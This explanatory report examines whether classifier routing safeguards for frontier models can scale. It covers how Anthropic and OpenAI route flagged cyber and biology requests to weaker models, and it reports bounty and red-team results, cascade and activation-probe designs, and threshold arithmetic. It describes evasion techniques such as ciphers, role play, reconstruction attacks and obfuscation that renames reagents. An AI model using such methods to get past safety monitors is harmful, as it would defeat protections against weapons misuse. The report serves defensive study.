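# Whether routing-based safeguards can scale as AI models become more capable

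## What a routing safeguard does and why its scaling is in question

A routing safeguard is an automated safety classifier that stands between users and a powerful AI model. It scores each request on whether it belongs to a restricted category, and the score determines whether the powerful model answers, a weaker model answers, or the request gets no answer. OpenAI introduced such a safeguard for cybersecurity requests with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Anthropic followed in June with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguard also covered biology and chemistry. The aim is to give most people the powerful model for most of what they do, and to withhold it only from requests that could lead to serious harm. To scale, the safeguard has to keep working as the guarded model grows more capable, the developer restricts more kinds of request, and attackers learn what gets through.

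### From request to answer

Fable 5's classifiers run on every request, such as one for an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to break into the computer running it. They also cover everything the model reads along with the request, including stored memory, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. An attached document can therefore trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

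If the score stays below the threshold for flagging a request, Fable answers and the user notices nothing. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that Fable answered every request in more than 95% of early sessions. The exploit request scores above the threshold, so the classifier keeps Fable from responding and the application runs the same request on a less capable fallback model. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The rest of the conversation stays with Opus unless the user switches back, which may cause another fallback at once because the exploit request is still part of the conversation.

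Sometimes a classifier fires after Fable has started answering. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for programmers, that the text written so far then remains and Opus continues from where Fable stopped. They add that programmers who call Fable from their own software must set up this fallback themselves. Otherwise a flagged request returns only a refusal, so the safeguard reroutes requests in Anthropic's own apps but by default only blocks them elsewhere. Opus also has its own safeguards, which may block the exploit request as well.

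For a short time after its launch, Fable 5 had hidden restrictions on some questions about language-model research, which could change a reply without the user knowing why. Anthropic withdrew them on 10 June 2026, and Edwin Arbus, who handles its product and community communication, later conceded that not disclosing them had been a mistake (Infobae, *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic ante quejas*, 2026). A visible fallback now covers a narrow set of such requests.

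On the day it launched Fable 5, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable therefore still has the dangerous abilities, and Anthropic uses a classifier to restrict access to them. If the classifier fails to flag a restricted request, the request reaches a model with the abilities of Mythos, and the only remaining protection is the model's trained tendency to refuse.

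### Errors, and why they are hard to avoid

A classifier can make two kinds of error. Suppose it scores requests from 0 to 100 and flags those above a threshold of 60, which go to a fallback model. A pharmacology student's question about how snake venom lowers blood pressure scores 40, so Fable answers it. A request to make a venom toxin more potent scores 85 and goes to the fallback model. But when someone words the toxin request as routine drug research, it scores 55 and Fable answers it. This is a false negative, or miss, meaning a restricted request that the system does not flag. Lowering the threshold to 30 would catch it, but would also flag the student's question. That would be a false positive, meaning an allowed request that the system flags. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so to reduce both, the developer needs a classifier that better distinguishes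 restricted requests from allowed ones.

Some biological research is dual use, meaning that the same capability serves both legitimate and harmful ends. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two examples. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. The words of a request in such a field may not settle whether it is dangerous, since a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker could send the same sentence. Even a system that understood text perfectly would make mistakes, because the danger depends on who is asking and why, which the text often omits.

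How much harm a miss does depends on uplift, meaning what a model enables a person to do beyond what other available tools already allow. Naming the bacterium behind anthrax gives no uplift, because any encyclopedia has the name, but getting an amateur past a laboratory problem that normally takes an experienced virologist gives a great deal. Before the launch, Anthropic tested something closer to the second case by asking models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a component used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The test covered a single step in designing a therapy and did not measure what a weapons maker could achieve, but it explains why Anthropic stopped trusting its older, narrower block on questions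 about bioweapons.

Someone who words a toxin request as drug research, or asks for attack code as a scene in a thriller, is attempting a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks work for one request and have to be reworked for the next. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of restricted requests, letting someone use the model almost as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks probably can't be ruled out completely. It says it aims to make them so slow and costly to find that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

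### Routing for other purposes

Developers also route requests for reasons unrelated to misuse, most commonly to save money. They send easy questions to a fast, cheap model and hard ones to a model that spends longer reasoning. A mistake in this kind of routing wastes some money or produces a worse answer, and hardly anyone has a motive to cause one.

OpenAI put a router of that kind to a second use. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the person had selected. It argued that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better. Later that month, after strong reactions from users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained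 that the switch happened message by message and was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's 2025 system used a mechanism similar to Fable's, but it sent distressed users to a model that OpenAI considered better suited to the conversation, and it withheld no ability from anyone. A routing safeguard, as this report uses the term, sends users to a model chosen because it can do less. It also has to work against people trying to defeat it, which a router for emotional conversations mostly does not. Good results with the 2025 system would therefore be weak evidence about whether Fable's safeguard can last.

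### Deployments in 2026

The first system of the stricter kind came with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that watch for suspicious cyber activity and route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. The company expected them to affect a very small portion of traffic. Anthropic has since extended the approach through several releases. Details of the later releases come from the company's help pages, including *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, and from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In the table, "distillation" means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one.

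| 2026 | Guarded model | Requests that fall back | Fallback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | GPT-5.2 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; distillation | Opus 4.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Cybersecurity; dual-use biology; distillation; some development of frontier language models | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology |
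| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Cybersecurity; dual-use biology; some development of frontier language models | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for the rest |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cybersecurity and most biology research, among others | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology |

The restrictions have also spread to Opus, the tier below Fable. In July, Anthropic saw no need for a biology fallback on Opus 5, which it judged less capable than Fable 5 at long, real-world research tasks. Two months later, Opus 5.5 came out with biology classifiers similar to Fable's because its abilities had risen. Opus 5 still answers biology requests that the newer models may not, though its cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8. Each generation of ordinary models seems to need more of the protection that Anthropic first built for its strongest model.

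Other developers have chosen different safeguards for their newest models. When OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra for release in September, it warned that the safeguards could slow, pause or stop a task. ChatGPT and Codex users might have to review a flagged action, while a task running through the API would stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Google has trained Gemini 4 Argon to refuse dangerous requests and added three real-time checks against jailbreaks. The last check monitors the model's reasoning and can end a conversation, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, which doesn't mention any transfer to a weaker model. Most of the public evidence on routing in the strict sense therefore comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that routing works.

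### Why developers route

One alternative to routing is to withhold the model from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected defenders and providers of critical software. Google did it for about two weeks with Argon, which went first to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Withholding a model prevents the public from misusing it, but also denies it to people such as accountants and web developers, whose work carries none of the risk. Anthropic estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It preferred to block almost all of biology at launch, release the model for everything else, and narrow the block later. This was a commercial decision as well as a safety one, but it does benefit ordinary users.

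All developers also rely to some extent on training the model to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials, and left ambiguous traffic to the classifiers. This division makes sense because refusing a dual-use request fails honest users, but answering it may help a malicious one. A fallback model gives honest users something in between, which Anthropic calls a far better experience than an outright refusal. It presumably also lets the company set a more cautious threshold than customers would otherwise accept. All of this depends on the fallback model being unable to do the dangerous part of the task, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported was true of Opus 4.8.

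Using a separate classifier also has practical advantages. A jailbreak that gets the model to cooperate still has to get past the classifier. Anthropic can also retrain a classifier without retraining Fable, and did so for biology within about two months of the launch. It can loosen the classifiers for vetted users, an arrangement known as trusted access, so one model can serve as both Fable and Mythos. A developer that limits a capability during training loses this flexibility. Anthropic did this in Fable 5.2 for certain skills that could speed up AI development. Mythos 5.2 shares the underlying model, so those skills are presumably limited for its vetted users too.

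### What scaling depends on

It is unclear whether classifiers can keep up as the models they guard become more capable. Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller than the model they guard and reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. To recognise a dangerous request, a classifier may need some understanding of what the answer would make possible. A broad block hides this problem because recognising that a question is about biology takes little understanding. The problem grows as the developer narrows the block and the classifier has to separate harmless virology questions from harmful ones.

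Errors also grow with the number of restricted categories. An ordinary request has to pass every check, so each new category adds another chance of a false positive, and each new check also misses some requests it should catch. Whether the total number of errors stays tolerable depends on how accurate each check is and how much their mistakes overlap.

The safeguard has a short track record. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after launch, and the company has since restored the model and loosened its classifiers more than once. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer requests than Fable 5.1 with equally robust safeguards. If that is right, the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Fewer blocks alone cannot establish this, because a more lenient classifier would also block fewer requests.

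## How the classifier reaches its decision

Two Anthropic papers describe how the company builds safety classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic method, and a successor from January 2026 made it run on far less compute. The classifiers in both papers stop an answer instead of passing the request to a fallback model, but the scoring that comes before either step is the same.

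### From written rules to training data

The method begins with a constitution, a plain-language list of content to restrict and content to allow. Sharma and colleagues printed one for chemical weapons. It restricts conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's strictest list. It allows dozens of other topics, from the chemistry of soap to high-school laboratory work. The allowed list also includes crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier should leave those to other safeguards.

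A language model then writes the training examples. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, because an ordinary model would refuse to write many of the examples. The model produces requests for every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals.

Examples like these are too direct to prepare a classifier for disguised requests. Anthropic therefore creates variations through augmentation, which changes an example's form but keeps its meaning and label. It might translate a request to purify a nerve agent, paraphrase it, or put it in a known jailbreak template, sometimes combining several of these changes. Anthropic also gives a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and has it invent new ones, including attacks that span several messages. The training data also includes harmless requests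 from outside contractors.

The classifier is quick to adapt because its training examples are generated from a list of rules, called a constitution. To restrict a new subject, the developer edits the list, generates new examples and retrains, without collecting real requests from people planning attacks. The drawback is that the classifier's quality depends on the rules. If a rule wrongly restricts a legitimate research technique, every example of that technique generated from it is mislabeled.

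### Scoring the request and the answer

Anthropic trained two language models as classifiers on this data. The input classifier estimates the probability that a prompt requests restricted content. Its training also covers prompts that set up a code for the answer, because a coded answer may look harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the code.

The output classifier has a harder task. Users expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the classifier has to judge an answer of which it has only part. Each training example has one label for the complete answer: y = 1 if it is harmful and y = 0 if it is harmless. The classifier gives a new probability after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the training penalises each probability according to how far it is from y. As training goes on, Anthropic gradually replaces the probability at each token with the highest one so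 far:

p(t) = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

This matches what happens in use. Once a score exceeds the threshold the answer stops, and a low score later on can't restart it.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the classifier stops answers soon enough. In about 1.2% of some 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the user would have received harmful information before the classifier stopped the answer.

### The tests of 2025

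Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bounty programme, in which it paid outsiders to find weaknesses. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. A question counted as answered if the reply had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's reply. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, but claim only "over 3,000" because the estimate is uncertain. None of the 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions, and nine showed answers to more than six.

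However, the prototype was far too strict for real use, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A system that refuses that much will also stop many attacks. The bounty therefore showed that a classifier can resist universal jailbreaks if it also refuses much ordinary traffic, but not whether anyone would accept so many refusals.

Anthropic then built a more practical version from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak prompts that Anthropic generated, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research. The classifiers increased compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000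 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. People who asked about chemistry noticed the classifiers more than other users did.

Sharma and colleagues tried a sample of prompts from the bounty on several versions of the system, which indicates how much of the protection came from the classifiers. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, and ordinary refusal training only reduced this to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Participants had designed these prompts to get past a guarded model, so the prompts are harder to refuse than typical harmful requests, but they are also the kind most likely to get past a classifier.

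In February 2025 Anthropic let the public test a version of the classifier designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic later reported that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours over a week trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got all eight answered in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one. The most successful methods included ciphers, role play and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones.

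The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have fixed a weakness as soon as it noticed one. Still, a few hundred people found a universal jailbreak in only a week.

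### How much a partial leak matters

Both tests produced many partial successes, in which an attacker got only some answers or got answers with some of the detail missing. Sharma and colleagues argue that such leaks are worth much less than they appear. In their simple model, a weapon takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and an answer with half the detail gives 50%. The best participant in the bounty got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a detailed answer for 60% of steps and a half-detailed one for the rest. The average chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, lowering the chance per step from 0.95 to 0.77 reduces the chance of finishing by about five orders of magnitude.

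The result depends heavily on the assumption that a builder can't retry a failed step. If a builder could repeat each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the chance of completing each step would rise to 99.75% without the classifiers and about 95% with them. The chance of completing all 50 steps would then be roughly 88% without the classifiers and 7% with them, so the classifiers would reduce it about thirteenfold instead of a hundred-thousandfold. Real laboratory work allows many repeats, and Sharma and colleagues note that people can recover from errors by asking further questions. They present the model as an illustration, and it can't be relied on for more than that.

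### Reading both sides of the exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the original design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters the pieces of a harmful question through a long text, such as a computer program, and asks the model to assemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The output classifier checks only the answer, which appears to be about food.

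These attacks also make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The lower accuracy makes the model less useful to a weapons maker, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic responded by replacing the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. If a user writes in the prompt that "food flavorings" stands for reagents, the classifier can use this when it scores the answer. Red teamers, people whom Anthropic invited to attack the system, made 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier and found two serious weaknesses, meaning ones that produced detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. They had found 13 in 695,000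 attempts on a rebuilt version of the original system, about twice the rate. The change increased the computation needed for the safeguard by about 50%, because a larger classifier now had to read every answer.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade reduces this cost by running a cheap check on everything and a costlier check only on what looks suspicious. Let c1 be the cost of the cheap check per request, c2 the cost of the costly check, and e the share of requests that the first stage escalates to the second. The average cost per request is then:

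c1 + e × c2

In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half of what the large classifier would use if it ran on every request. The first stage accounts for 77% of those 0.43 units, the same share Cunningham and colleagues report, so further savings had to come mainly from reducing the first stage's compute.

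The cascade also gives harmful requests a second way to escape. Let r1 be the share of harmful requests that the first stage escalates, and r2 the share of those escalated requests that the second stage flags. The cascade then catches this share of all harmful requests:

r1 × r2

Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests, with r1 at 90% and r2 at 95%. The first stage escalates 900, and the second flags 855 of them. Of the 145 that get through, 100 never reached the second stage, so a perfect second stage would catch only the other 45.

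Lowering the threshold of the first stage helps more. If it escalates 98% of the harmful requests, the same second stage catches 931 of them. The second stage also examines more harmless requests, which uses more compute, but it clears most of these, so few users notice. Anthropic therefore set the first stage to escalate the vast majority of the attacks in its test data and accepted many false alarms.

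r2 must be measured on escalated requests, because testing each stage alone doesn't show how much their misses overlap. Suppose each stage, tested alone, catches 90% of harmful requests. If both stages miss the same requests, the second stage flags every harmful request that reaches it, and the cascade catches 90%. If they miss entirely different requests, the cascade catches only 80%. Multiplying the two separate test results gives 81% in both cases.

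### Activation probes

The cheapest first stage so far uses work that the guarded model has already done. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. An activation probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

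Here a stands for the activations, w for the weights, b for a constant, and σ for a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training finds values of w and b that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

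During training, Anthropic averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, because a probe that reacted to every suspicious token would raise constant false alarms. It also gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Otherwise the probe would learn from exchanges that turn harmful later to treat innocent openings as suspicious. On a set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the best probe let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost as few as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is a good reason not to let it make the final decision alone.

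In the finished system, a probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a Haiku 4.5 classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic also argues that a probe is harder to fool because a model's internal activations are harder to manipulate than what it writes. A harmful request that the probe scores below the threshold never reaches the classifier, so neither advantage helps in that case.

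Anthropic ran this system on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges. The probe uses almost no compute, so the system averages about 0.055 units on the scale used above. This is roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43 units, the same reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

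Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs as follows.

| Design | Compute (original = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Red-teaming attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

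The compute saving is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Red teamers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work. At the earlier cascade's rate they would have found about two, and at the original design's rate about four, so finding only one could easily be luck. The rates are also not strictly comparable, because Anthropic had by then replaced half of the target questions and given participants practice questions.

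Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. Compared with the rebuilt original in the table, the drop is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one, so Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals in exchange for using much less compute.

No red teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Failure to find a jailbreak in a bounty is therefore weak evidence about what better-equipped attackers can do.

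Faults in the surrounding software can also defeat a good classifier. During the first bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error. The system had been sending users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade for biology, but its first stage is a fast classifier that only checks whether the content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, assesses whether the content is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with their own first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts.

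The simpler task should give the first stage a high r1 but also a larger e, because every homework question about cells goes to the reasoning model too. This may be manageable on a general chat service, but at a pharmaceutical company nearly all traffic would need the reasoning model's check. A topic classifier also depends on the topic being visible, and an attacker can hide it by renaming reagents as food flavorings.

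Judging the monitor requires its recall, which is r1 × r2 for the whole cascade, and its precision, the share of flagged requests that are restricted. Tests of the model it protects cannot measure either. For example, the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure the model without its production classifiers, so they show how well Astra resists once a request has got past the monitor.

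*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes an outside test of that model's safeguards using BioTIER, a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. The best performers refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts by combining the model's own refusals with system-level safeguards. Because the test measures both together, a model that refuses reliably could make up for a weak monitor, or the reverse.

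The model's own refusals do not necessarily improve with each release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after jailbreak resistance regressed. A monitor that relies on refusals to catch what it misses may therefore need higher recall to keep overall protection the same.

### Which costs grow with the guarded model

The compute needed to run a separate classifier depends on the size of the classifier and the amount of text it reads. A classifier built from Haiku needs the same compute to read a page whether a small model or Mythos wrote it. If the guarded model needs more compute and the classifier stays the same, the classifier uses a smaller share of the total. A probe needs more compute as the guarded model grows, because a larger model has more activations, but the probe's compute rises more slowly than the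 model's. Doubling the width of every layer roughly doubles the probe's compute and quadruples the model's.

This assumes that a small classifier remains good enough. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. If stronger models require larger classifiers, c2 will grow too, but a cascade limits the added compute. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, a second stage that used as much compute per request as the guarded model would add only about 5.5% to total compute.

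Costs rise faster when the developer can't filter out as much traffic. Escalating half of all requests to that same second stage, as could happen with customers who work on restricted subjects all day, would add 50% to the cost. OpenAI already runs a different kind of monitor that checks all of Astra's tool use outside the company for harmful actions the model takes on its own. OpenAI describes the compute cost of this monitor as significant.

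Anthropic also has to train a new probe for each model it guards, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model. Training a probe is cheap, but testing it is expensive because it takes skilled people. Cunningham and colleagues found that relying on automated tests alone can lead developers to prepare for a narrow set of attacks, and they recommend regular red teaming by people. Their programme paid up to $35,000 for a successful jailbreak. Someone also has to decide whether the answers a red teamer extracts would help to build a weapon, and the automatic grading in the first bounty had trouble telling general knowledge from usable instructions. That judgement requires more expertise as the guarded model's answers become more advanced, so the cost of testing is likely to grow even if the cost of running the classifier does not.

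## Where the threshold is set and what it costs users

A classifier produces a score, and the company must decide how high that score has to be before the powerful model stops answering. Anthropic set this threshold low for its Fable models, knowing that many harmless requests would go to a weaker model. It has since reported several large drops in the number of requests it blocks. Unless the classifiers have become more accurate, these drops don't suggest that the safeguard can keep pace with stronger models.

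### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the company's deliberate over-blocking a "safety margin". The margin is a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier flags so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable answers a request only if it looks clearly safe.

The cybersecurity classifiers show where this band lies. In a post about them, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

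- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or hiding malware from antivirus software, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual use is the daily work of professional security testers, such as developing exploits.
- Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models can already find.
- Benign use includes debugging, installing patches and analysing logs.

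Anthropic wants the classifiers to flag everything in the first two groups. It expects to allow many low-risk requests but still blocks "a large fraction" of them. It acknowledges that the margin also catches some benign work.

The safeguard is working as designed when it routes an honest security tester's exploit request to a fallback model, but routing a programmer's debugging request there is a false positive. Both users lose access to Fable for that request, and a published count of blocks includes both cases.

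Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch because a harmful request that the classifiers missed could do more damage. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company believed that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups trying to build chemical or biological weapons. The model also scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the cyber safeguards in the month before launch, but the classifiers were still imprecise, and a wide margin allowed the company to release the model before it had improved them.

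The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only one narrow kind of request past the classifier. If the threshold is well below the score of a dangerous request, a weak jailbreak may unblock only requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless. Anthropic puts the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this minor category.

### A rule for setting the threshold

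A developer can derive the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, C_FN the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a particular request is harmful. If the classifier flags the request, there is a probability of 1 − p that it has flagged a harmless one, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it lets the request through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when:

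(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Rearranging this gives the rule. Flag the request when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.1%. If a new model makes a miss ten times worse, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. A request with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being harmful would have gone through before, but now it falls back. The developer should tolerate less doubt about whether the same request, scored by the same classifier, is harmless, because the guarded model has become more dangerous.

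Anthropic doesn't quantify these tradeoffs when it explains its decisions, but its reasoning is similar. It accepted many false positives in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic, but it didn't do so for Opus 5, which it considered less dangerous in that field. Cybersecurity requests also trigger fallbacks less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

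The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false negative to the harm from a false positive, so it stays the same if both double. The harm from a false positive can grow too, because an honest user loses more when a weaker model takes over from a more capable Fable. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's own results as a measure of this loss. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The two models have identical weights, and paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

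False positives also cost the developer money. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi argues that the realistic alternative to Fable falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. This is a good argument for releasing Fable with a wide margin instead of withholding it, but it doesn't help decide how wide the margin should be after release. The blogger also wants Anthropic to reduce the fallback rate to 1% and then 0.1%.

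Under the rule, a developer that sends flagged requests to a fallback model can also justify a more cautious threshold than one that refuses them, because a false positive leaves the user with a weaker answer instead of none.

The harm from a miss can also fall over time, because uplift depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would rate zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A developer can therefore relax its threshold for abilities that have become commonplace while tightening it for new ones. Honest users end up worse off only if the new restrictions affect more of their requests than the lifted ones did.

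### How much better the classifier has to become

A simple model shows how a stricter limit on misses affects honest users. Suppose a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) for each group of requests, with an average of 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of each group score within 1 point of its average. The distance between the averages, here 4, is the separation, which measures how well the classifier tells the groups apart.

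To miss only 1% of harmful requests, the developer has to set the threshold at 1.67, which is 2.33 below the harmful average. About 4.7% of harmless requests score above that threshold and fall back. If a more dangerous model arrives and the developer will accept only 0.1% misses, the threshold has to drop to 0.91, which is 3.09 below the harmful average. About 18% of harmless requests then fall back, nearly four times as many as before.

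The developer can avoid this only with a better classifier. The threshold has to return to 1.67 to flag 4.7% of harmless requests again, and harmful requests have to average 3.09 above the threshold for only 0.1% of them to be missed. The separation must therefore be 1.67 + 3.09 = 4.76. The last row of the table repeats the calculation for a limit of 0.01%.

| Misses allowed | Threshold at separation 4 | Harmless requests flagged at separation 4 | Separation needed to flag only 4.7% |
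|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.67 | 4.7% | 4.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 18% | 4.76 |
| 0.01% | 0.28 | 39% | 5.39 |

If the guarded model becomes more dangerous, the classifier has to improve just to keep false positives level. Otherwise, more and more honest users lose access to the model. The last column shows that the second tenfold cut in misses needs a smaller improvement than the first (0.63 against 0.76). But this result assumes that scores follow a bell curve, in which extreme scores are very rare. Real traffic contains strange but harmless requests, and attackers try to make harmful requests score low, so the improvement needed in practice is probably larger.

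In the same model, a wider margin lets fewer disguised requests through. If attackers learn to reword their requests so that every harmful score drops by 1, the share of misses rises from 1% to about 9% with the threshold at 1.67. With the wider margin, where the threshold is 0.91, it rises from 0.1% to about 1.8%, which is about a fifth as many misses.

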